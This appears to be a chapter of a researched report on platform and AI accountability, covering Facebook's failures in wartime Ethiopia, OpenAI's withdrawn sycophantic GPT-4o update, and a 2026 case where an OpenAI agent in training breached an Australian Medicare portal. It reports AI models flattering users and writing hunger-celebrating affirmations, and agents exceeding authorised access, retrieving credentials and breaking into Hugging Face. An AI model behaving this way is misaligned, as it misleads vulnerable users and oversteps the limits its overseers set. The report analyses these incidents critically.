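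That is still difficult to prove. The board's April 2015 statement to shareholders is vague, and there is no sign that the directors knew of the activists' warnings. The later statements are more promising for Amnesty, because by 2017 more of the company's staff had received the warnings. But the commission generally has only five years to seek a fine and ten to recover profits from deliberate fraud, and the ten years for the 2015 statement ran out three months after the submission.

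No outcome is public. The commission usually investigates in confidence and does not have to tell complainants whether it has opened a case, so its silence could mean that it is investigating or that it decided long ago not to.

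## The war in Ethiopia and the same gaps in moderation

In November 2020, three years after the Myanmar army's campaign against the Rohingya, war broke out in northern Ethiopia between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the Tigray region. The war lasted two years and, by one estimate, killed up to 600,000 civilians. All sides committed atrocities. Officials, militias and neighbours in other regions increasingly treated ordinary Tigrayans as rebels, and many of these people called Tigrayans rebels on Facebook.

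By the time of the war in Ethiopia, Facebook had admitted that it was too slow in Myanmar, hired reviewers there and paid for a human rights assessment, so Ethiopia shows how far it applied the lesson elsewhere. Ethiopia was a smaller market, with about 6.4 million Facebook users in 2021, about 5% of the population. But journalists got much of their information from Facebook, as Befekadu Hailu, who runs an Ethiopian digital rights group, explained in Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). A rumour on Facebook could therefore reach people who had never used it.

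### Warnings before the war

In 2019 Befekadu's group arranged a meeting between Facebook's East Africa team and 20 Ethiopian activists. The activists complained that the platform kept showing them posts they did not want to see. According to Befekadu, a company official replied that users determined what they saw by reacting to posts. A Tigrayan activist who met the team that year remembers warning that the result would be "violent" and "horrific".

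Both men spoke to Amnesty International in 2023, after the war, so hindsight may have sharpened their memories. Other warnings can be dated with more certainty. David Kaye, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, visited Ethiopia in December 2019 and urged social media companies to give local groups a rapid way to report the most dangerous posts. In June 2020 gunmen murdered Hachalu Hundessa, a popular singer from the Oromo ethnic group, and calls for revenge spread on Facebook as mobs attacked people. Soon afterwards Facebook translated its Community Standards into Amharic, the federal government's working language, just as it had translated them into Burmese after a riot.

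In an open letter that July, a group of organizations and human rights defenders asked Facebook to stop amplifying incitement in Ethiopia, temporarily restrict sharing, and assess the company's effect on human rights there. In October, about three weeks before the war began, Facebook replied that it had "researched, built and deployed multiple interventions".

### How Facebook ranked countries

Platformer's *The tier list*, which draws on the documents Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, describes a meeting at the end of 2019 at which Facebook sorted the world's countries into tiers for protecting elections. Brazil, India and the United States were in tier zero, where staff monitored the platform continuously from "war rooms". Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in tier one and got most of the same help. Another 22 countries were in tier two and had no war rooms. Everywhere else,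 Facebook would look at election posts only if reviewers escalated them.

Facebook also kept a list of "at-risk countries", where it thought the platform might help incite violence. In 2020 it put Ethiopia at the highest level of risk, along with Myanmar and Pakistan. Yet it had no misinformation classifier for any of the three, and no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia. According to Amnesty International, its automatic removal system could not read the local script. Facebook had a similar problem with Zawgyi in Myanmar.

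An internal note explains part of the gap. After Facebook declared a country a priority, it typically needed a year to build a hate speech classifier and improve enforcement. The note's author advised building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and using quicker tools where the violence was temporary. This is a sensible way to ration engineers, but it gives peaceful countries low priority, so if war breaks out, they typically have to wait a year for a classifier. Facebook put Amharic and Oromo on its list of languages for better automatic detection in the first half of 2021, after the war had begun. Haugen said the company usually added a language "under crisis conditions".

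Some employees wanted to avoid the wait by using software that looks for suspicious behaviour among networks of accounts and needs little knowledge of the language. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that they pushed to use it in smaller at-risk countries such as Ethiopia, although it was still experimental. The Myanmar activists had made a similar suggestion about the Messenger chain letters in 2018.

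Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company allotted resources by the UN principles BSR had used, which put the gravest and most widespread harms first. She also said that Facebook's systems regularly scanned the world for signs of unrest, so a country's tier did not alone determine what it received. No company can give every country the same protection, and the principles do not require it. But by Sissons's standard, Ethiopia should have been among the first countries to receive resources, because Facebook had put it at the highest level of risk.

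### Languages and money

In 2021 Facebook had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages. That figure doesn't show how many reviewers each language had, and it includes languages for which the company had no classifier.

Ethiopians speak 85 languages. Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, employed about 25 people to review Ethiopian posts in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, and Meta later added Somali. These are the country's four most widely spoken languages and probably account for most of its posts.

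The 25 reviewers covered 6.4 million users, or one reviewer for every 256,000 users. That was about seven times the coverage Myanmar had in 2015 and somewhat less than it had in late 2018. Reviewers said Sama expected them to decide each item in 50 to 55 seconds, so the whole team could handle at most about 14,000 items in an eight-hour day. Ethiopia was also at war, so a ratio that might be adequate for a peaceful country was much too low.

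In 2020 Facebook employees acknowledged that the company could not review Amharic adequately and that language barriers stopped Ethiopians from reporting posts. In 2021 they called the risk of violence in Ethiopia "dire" and rated the company's ability to deal with incitement there zero out of three. Another employee wrote that Facebook lacked "human review capacity" for Ethiopia before that year's election.

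The reviewers also had trouble getting the rules changed. During the war, people began using "junta" and "daytime hyenas" as insults for Tigrayans in general. A former Sama reviewer whom Amnesty International calls Taye said that he and his colleagues reported such terms to quality analysts, who passed them to specialists in Ireland, and that an answer could take months.

The best-known spending figures come from another report on Haugen's documents, published by *The New York Times* in October 2021. According to that report, Facebook assigned 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although only about 10% of its daily users lived in North America. That is roughly 60 times as much time per user. The figures cover only misinformation, not spending on hate speech or on reviewers in general. A company spokesman called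 them incomplete because they left out outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. Counting those fact-checkers would narrow the gap, but they would have to do an enormous amount of work to close it. Platformer reports that some countries, apparently including Ethiopia, had no fact-checking partners.

Facebook was also trying to spend less on user reports. In a May 2019 note, "Maximizing the Value of Human Review", an employee announced that the company would make hate speech harder to report and would automatically close reports about posts that few people had seen or that did not seem severe. The employee wrote that reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports and that the company was spending more on outside reviewers than it had budgeted. Activists in Myanmar had long suspected that Facebook closed reports unread, and the note shows that by 2019 it was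 planning to do so as policy. The 75% figure is weak support for the change in a country like Ethiopia, where reviewers were hurried and the figure left out people who could not use the reporting tool.

A document from April 2020 suggests that Facebook cared about protecting engagement as well as saving money. It discusses "soft actions", which stop short of removing a post. Its author wrote that "Mark doesn't think we should go broad" and that Facebook would not launch them if they significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions", the engagement measure that its ranking system had aimed to raise since 2018. Facebook made an exception for some places, including Ethiopia, where it planned to try soft actions temporarily. The author was paraphrasing Mark Zuckerberg, whose own words may have been different.

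### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor at the university in Bahir Dar, a city in the Amhara region. An anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with more than 50,000 followers, published two posts about him, which Amnesty International dates to October 2021. Commenters called him a snake. Some complained that the page was warning him when people should be going to his house.

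| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2021 | The page posts the professor's photograph, says he is "hiding" at the university and accuses him of "abuses" |
| 10 October | A second post names his neighbourhood and accuses him of theft and of helping to massacre people |
| 14 October | His son, Abrham Meareg, starts reporting the posts and gets no answer |
| October | Local groups flag the posts through a special channel and in two video meetings; the company agrees only to monitor them |
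| 3 November | Men follow the professor home from work and shoot him |
| 9 November | Meta publishes an account of its safety work in Ethiopia |
| 11 November | Abrham gets his first reply, 28 days after his first report |
| December 2022 | One of the posts is still circulating, according to Abrham |

The gunmen threatened to shoot anyone who helped the professor, and he lay in the street for seven hours as he died.

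The local groups were "trusted partners", organizations with a direct line to the company for reporting dangerous posts. Myanmar activists had asked for something very similar in June 2017. In this case the partners detected the danger and reported both posts to company staff while the professor was still alive. One partner told Business Insider, which first reported the meetings, that staff had said they were "not arbiters of the truth". The partners spoke anonymously, and the company has not published its own record of the meetings.

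The posts accusing a professor in Bahir Dar of stealing money put him in danger whether or not the accusations were true, because they showed his photograph and named his neighbourhood above comments urging people to go to his house. Staff in another country could not easily have checked the accusations, but they did not need to do so to recognize the danger. The company had spent too little on Ethiopia, but a classifier or another fifty reviewers would not have made much difference in this case, because staff had seen the posts and made a bad decision to leave them up.

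Abrham believes his father would be alive if Facebook had removed the posts. That is possible but hard to prove, because the first post had been up for five days before Abrham reported it, and people in Bahir Dar had time to read and share it. He says neighbours heard the killers mention the Facebook post repeatedly. His account is second-hand, but it connects particular posts to a particular death more closely than any published evidence about the soldiers in Rakhine does. It does not show that ranking contributed, since the page's followers might also have seen the posts in a chronological feed.

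Abrham knew about the posts in his case, but another victim's relatives did not. In December 2020, several Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman in the Oromia region, of supporting a rebel group. In late 2022, men killed him and his son Dawit at home while reciting the accusations. His daughter told Amnesty International that he had known about the posts but had not taken them seriously, and that the rest of the family learned of them only after his death. They could not have reported the posts in time, so a company that waits for relatives to complain will miss cases like this.

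### Meta's account

In its post of 9 November 2021, Meta said it was removing calls for violence in Ethiopia, improving its enforcement against hate speech and limiting the spread of posts already reshared more than twice. Its staff had found in 2019 that limiting reshares reduced harmful posts. In September 2023, Meta told Amnesty International that it had invested more in automatic detection in 2021, hired more Ethiopians and simplified its reporting tools. It rejected the findings of Amnesty's report but declined to discuss them in detail because of the lawsuit in Kenya.

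These were real improvements, and some came sooner after violence broke out than the equivalent steps had in Myanmar. But Facebook had known about the danger in advance, and it didn't need to know Amharic to limit reshares. In December 2021 the Oversight Board recommended an independent assessment of how people had used the platform to spread hatred and rumours in Ethiopia. Meta replied that it would "assess the feasibility" of one. Nearly two years later, Amnesty International found no sign that it had begun.

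For the first year or two, Facebook's staff could say that they did not understand Myanmar, but they had no such excuse in Ethiopia, which the company had put at the top of its own list of dangerous places. Facebook had become better at detecting risk, but it still gave moderation too few people and too little money, and did much of it too late.

### The lawsuit in Kenya

In December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya, where Sama's reviewers worked. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, joined him, as did Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher at Amnesty International whom Facebook posts had called a TPLF agent. Amnesty supports the case as an interested party, so its report on Ethiopia is not a neutral source, though much of the report is based on Facebook's own documents.

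The petitioners argue that Meta violated Kenya's constitution by recommending posts that incited violence, by failing to remove them, and by treating users in Africa worse than users elsewhere. The last claim is about how the company allocates its staff and money, and the leaked tiers are obvious evidence for it. The petitioners want changes to the ranking system, more reviewers, and two funds for victims of ordinary and sponsored posts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) puts the combined size of the funds at £1.8 billion.

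Meta asked the court to strike out the case. It argued that it was an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that its contractor had stopped reviewing posts in Nairobi in March 2023. It also pointed to Facebook's terms of service, which require disputes to be heard in California courts. Section 230, the law that defeated the Rohingya refugees' case, would probably defeat this one there too.

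On 3 April 2025, in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Judge L. N. Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya ruled that the court could hear the case. He held that it concerned constitutional rights rather than a contract, and that a Kenyan court could consider what reviewers in Kenya had done or failed to do, even if the effects were felt abroad. The court's strongest reason to hear the case was that Meta had hired those reviewers, through a contractor. Mugambi also asked the chief justice to appoint a panel of at least three judges because the case raised new questions, including whether Meta's software discriminates between regions.

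The ruling does not mean the petitioners are likely to win, because Kenyan courts strike out only hopeless cases and Mugambi did not decide whether Meta had violated anyone's rights. The petitioners have since asked to add new evidence, and the court was due to hear Meta's objections on 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). Almost four years after the petitioners filed the case, the judges had not heard the main claims, and the truce that ended the war in Tigray had collapsed.

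## The ChatGPT update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, most of the warnings came from outsiders who struggled to reach anyone with authority. In April 2025, the doubts about a new version of ChatGPT came from employees whom OpenAI had asked to try it. OpenAI released the version anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that answered ChatGPT users by default. About 500 million people were using the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the episode. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did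 when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported for *The New York Times*. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it admitted that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

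### How thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, can result from how the model is trained. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

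OpenAI has not published its formula. A simplified version with two parts would be

$$\text{score} = (1 - w)\,Q + w\,U$$

where $Q$ is the reply's quality according to the company's other signals, $U$ is how likely a user is to give it a thumbs-up, and $w$ is the weight given to users' ratings. Suppose someone asks whether to quit their job and open the cereal cafe. To invent some numbers, a frank reply has a quality of 0.8 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply has a quality of 0.6 and a 90% chance. If ratings carry a tenth of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they carry four tenths, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes once ratings carry more than a third of the weight.

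This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. A user can rate a reply only by how it seems at the time, months before the cafe fails. Facebook's ranking by engagement had a similar weakness, since an angry comment could help a rumour rank higher.

OpenAI gave much the same explanation in what it called an early assessment. It believed that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff who examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

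Ratings probably weren't the only cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly published models after each stage of training. Before training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), another study of open models, found that one model's tendency to agree with a user's stated choice more than doubled during preference training.

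Yang and colleagues tested models much smaller than leading commercial ones and did not examine live ratings from a chatbot's users. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's account if GPT-4o already tended to flatter users and the new signal strengthened that tendency. In that case, removing the signal would return the model to its earlier level of flattery, which might still be too high.

### The launch decision

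OpenAI had made many versions of the update and put the most promising through several checks. Employees called the eventual winner HH.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best-scoring versions |
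| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model's replies felt in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

Only the safety tests could normally block a launch, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for the model included an instruction to avoid sycophancy, and some of its researchers were working on related problems, but the company had not made their work part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

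OpenAI says the update had done well in tests and trials, and that the company had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the team did so before the launch, as the article implies, OpenAI's description of a vague unease is too generous to the people who overruled the team. The employees were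 anonymous and speaking months later, but several gave the same account.

OpenAI's staff could easily have checked the testers' objection to HH's tone by giving HH and the existing version a few hundred bad business plans and counting how many each one praised. This would have measured what the testers had noticed, with only a short delay. Managers can reasonably overrule experts who dislike a change in tone. If the testers had complained about every update and users had been happy with each one, their complaint about HH would have been weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raised such objections or how often they turned out to be right.

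The user trial had the same weakness as the training, so it wasn't independent evidence in favour of HH. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, then tested it partly by measuring their approval. If people tend to prefer flattery, a larger trial would only have measured that preference more precisely. Only the hands-on testers were in a position to notice that users were approving of something bad for them.

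### Changes to the launch process

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good and the evidence of a problem was hard to quantify. It also began to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be minor.

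The promise about blocking launches is the most important, because it would have given the Model Behavior team's objection formal weight. But somebody must still decide when an impression is strong enough to stop a release, and outsiders cannot see the releases a company decides against.

In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help if people eventually tire of flattery, but HH had done well on daily return visits, and people who become dependent on a chatbot return often. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the heaviest users. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but either way a high return rate doesn't show that the chatbot is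 good for its users.

Tests of newer models show some progress and a new problem. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Older models tended to agree slightly more when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. Newer ones agreed less, by 28 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models agreed more than with the neutral question, by 24 points on average, including the models whose agreement had fallen most when the user added "right?"

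The study shows how a company could train a model out of agreeing when users ask for approval in one way, pass its own test, and leave the habit intact when they ask in other ways. Parikh warns that under those conditions "a fixed test will read as cured". Agreeing about a cat's name does no harm, and the study did not test whether the models endorse dangerous ideas. However, research by Cheng and colleagues, summarized in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that AI systems giving relationship advice validated users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

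### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reversal therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that OpenAI knew was still sycophantic, though less so.

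Signs of a more serious problem had appeared before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages and asked colleagues to look into them, so this warning reached OpenAI's leaders far more easily than the activists' warnings had reached Facebook's. But nobody knew how common such conversations were. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

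Some employees had worried about this for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Those cases show that the danger was real, but they don't show how common it was or how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

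### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

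By then ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million a week.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures a great deal. Suppose that 200,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that the company's software caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 160,000 people correctly and 400,000 by mistake, or 0.07% of users in total. If it flagged the same number of people with no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, the true number would be 1.12 million. Both 200,000 and 1.12 million would fit the published percentage if OpenAI reported the share of users its software flagged without correcting for errors.

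The estimates also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. In any group of 800 million people, some will be in crisis in a given week, and many of them may turn to a chatbot for help. OpenAI could learn more by checking whether such signs became more common after the March and April updates, or among the people who tried HH before its launch. OpenAI made no such comparison in its October post, but it did report that clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the latest version of GPT-5, the default model since August, than from GPT-4o.

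On OpenAI's new test of difficult mental health conversations, the October version behaved as intended 92% of the time, up from 27% for the August version. This is a substantial improvement, though OpenAI designed the comparison and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had chosen unusually hard cases, so the August model failed a smaller share of distressed users than the test result suggests. Still, the company had presented that model as safer than GPT-4o, and only later tests showed how much it could improve. OpenAI now includes emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in its standard safety tests for new models.

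The pressure to raise usage continued. That same October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The lawsuits

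The first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks. His parents allege that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), he died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents blame GPT-4o's general design.

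National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, to which the stricter rules on defective products would not apply. OpenAI would probably find it harder than Meta to rely on Section 230, because the replies were generated by its own model rather than written by another user.

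Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. These are allegations, and everything known about the April update is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it did not intend the behaviour. The suits may still establish what the testers said before the launch, since courts can order OpenAI to produce its internal messages.

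### Days at OpenAI and years in Myanmar

OpenAI reversed the April update within days, whereas Facebook took more than five years to admit its failures in Myanmar, largely because OpenAI's fault was easier to see. The flattery affected users everywhere at once, and many complained publicly in a language OpenAI's staff could read. Any employee could confirm the problem in a minute by describing a terrible idea to ChatGPT. The fault was also easier to fix, because OpenAI could restore an earlier version, while Facebook had to find people who read Burmese and rebuild its reporting tools.

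OpenAI was slower to recognize the harm that happened in private. A person who comes to believe over several weeks that they live in a simulation is unlikely to complain about the chatbot that agrees with them. About seven months passed between the March emails and the October estimates. That was still much faster than Facebook, which never published a count of how much hatred its users in Myanmar saw. In 2026 OpenAI still described detecting risks that become clear only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

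In both cases, people who understood the harm had to argue against favourable figures. Facebook could point to growing use in Myanmar, and OpenAI to a successful trial. But OpenAI's managers could understand the objection without a translator, and it came from colleagues whose job was to judge the model's behaviour, so better language coverage would not have changed the launch decision.

No published account shows whether OpenAI would have noticed the fault as quickly if it had appeared only in a language few users wrote in. The company's posts mention users "across every culture and context" but do not break down the ratings, trial results or complaints by language. If one user in a thousand wrote in Burmese, even a severe fault in Burmese replies would barely have moved the worldwide averages, and few of the testers could have spotted it. In April 2025, complaints from English speakers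 also protected Burmese speakers because OpenAI withdrew the same model for everyone.

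## The Australian Medicare breach and the duty to report AI incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as searching websites for a figure. Nobody complained about the breach because nobody outside the company knew of it. OpenAI told the government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

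OpenAI was still training and testing the model, which was not in public use. But OpenAI was running this work on the live internet, where the agent could affect people who had never heard of the experiment.

### From the breach to its discovery

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that such tasks teach a model to find and analyse public information, and that the model was supposed to use only published statistics. The model had difficulty finding the figure and took actions that OpenAI had not authorized. If the training score counted only whether the model found the answer, looking where it was not allowed would not have lowered its score. The experimental model also lacked some of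 the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. The government believes this too, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

The company had an earlier reason to check what its agents were doing. On 27 June, eight days after the breach, a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents using an improvised message board to move through a network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began reviewing its older training and test runs. Nothing published connects the June alert to the Medicare portal, and stopping the evaluation would not have undone the breach, but a review that began in June could have found it several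 weeks sooner.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
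| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The incident is public, and the government publishes terms for a review | 97 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its own account | 101 |

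Some reports date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in California.

### The month before the email

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, and the company understandably needed time to search what it described as billions of runs. The next 29 days are harder to defend. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

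A company can have good reasons to investigate first, since an early notice may be wrong and an agency that receives too many false alarms will stop reading them. But the email OpenAI eventually sent was only five paragraphs long and was still wrong or incomplete. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. The company may have discovered this in between, but that would strengthen the case for sending a short warning in August and correcting it later. Services Australia could not fix the weakness in its portal until it knew about it, and somebody else might have found it in the meantime.

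OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which agency staff checked once a day. Earlier in September, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles says Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it. Myanmar's officials did not know whom to call at Facebook during a riot in 2014, whereas OpenAI could get a meeting with the acting prime minister and still used the public inbox.

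The government was slow as well. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not ask the company for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it, and the government took nine to pass the news on. A legal reporting deadline for companies would have shortened only OpenAI's delay in reporting.

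OpenAI's agents had also retrieved data from three other Australian bodies. The company notified Victoria's health department on 10 September and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. It did not tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September, because the data the agents retrieved there appeared to be public and so did not meet OpenAI's "disclosure thresholds", which the company did not specify. OpenAI said agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls, so it apparently did not think the target needed to know about a failed attempt.

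Experts disagree about how serious the Medicare incident was. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the portal and suggested that the site itself may have permitted some of what the agent did. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's cyber defence agency, told the site that it was not yet clear whether the incident counted as a hack. OpenAI later published a fuller account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it accepted that its models had accessed the government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". On 6 October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and OpenAI conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

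### Australia's plans for a reporting law

Australia had no law that clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. Under the country's data breach scheme, the organization that holds the personal information must report a breach. In this case that would have been Services Australia, but an organization can't report a breach it doesn't know about. The prime minister's department set out to examine this gap, and its *Terms of Reference* asked the review to consider what AI companies should have to report, at what threshold and to whom.

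On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The same day, he announced a new AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The government has not released the review. Information Age reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents.

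The recommendation on reporting is more tentative than the announcement. It only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reporting of misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. There is no new duty or start date yet, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

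Two of the other recommendations could conflict. Under one, officials would consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants executives to face criminal liability because, he says, it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The other recommendation would protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses, much as Australia already limits what agencies can do with information that victims of cyberattacks volunteer. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old records. A company has less reason to search if it expects to find evidence that a prosecutor could use against it, so the protection will matter most if the offence becomes law.

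### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

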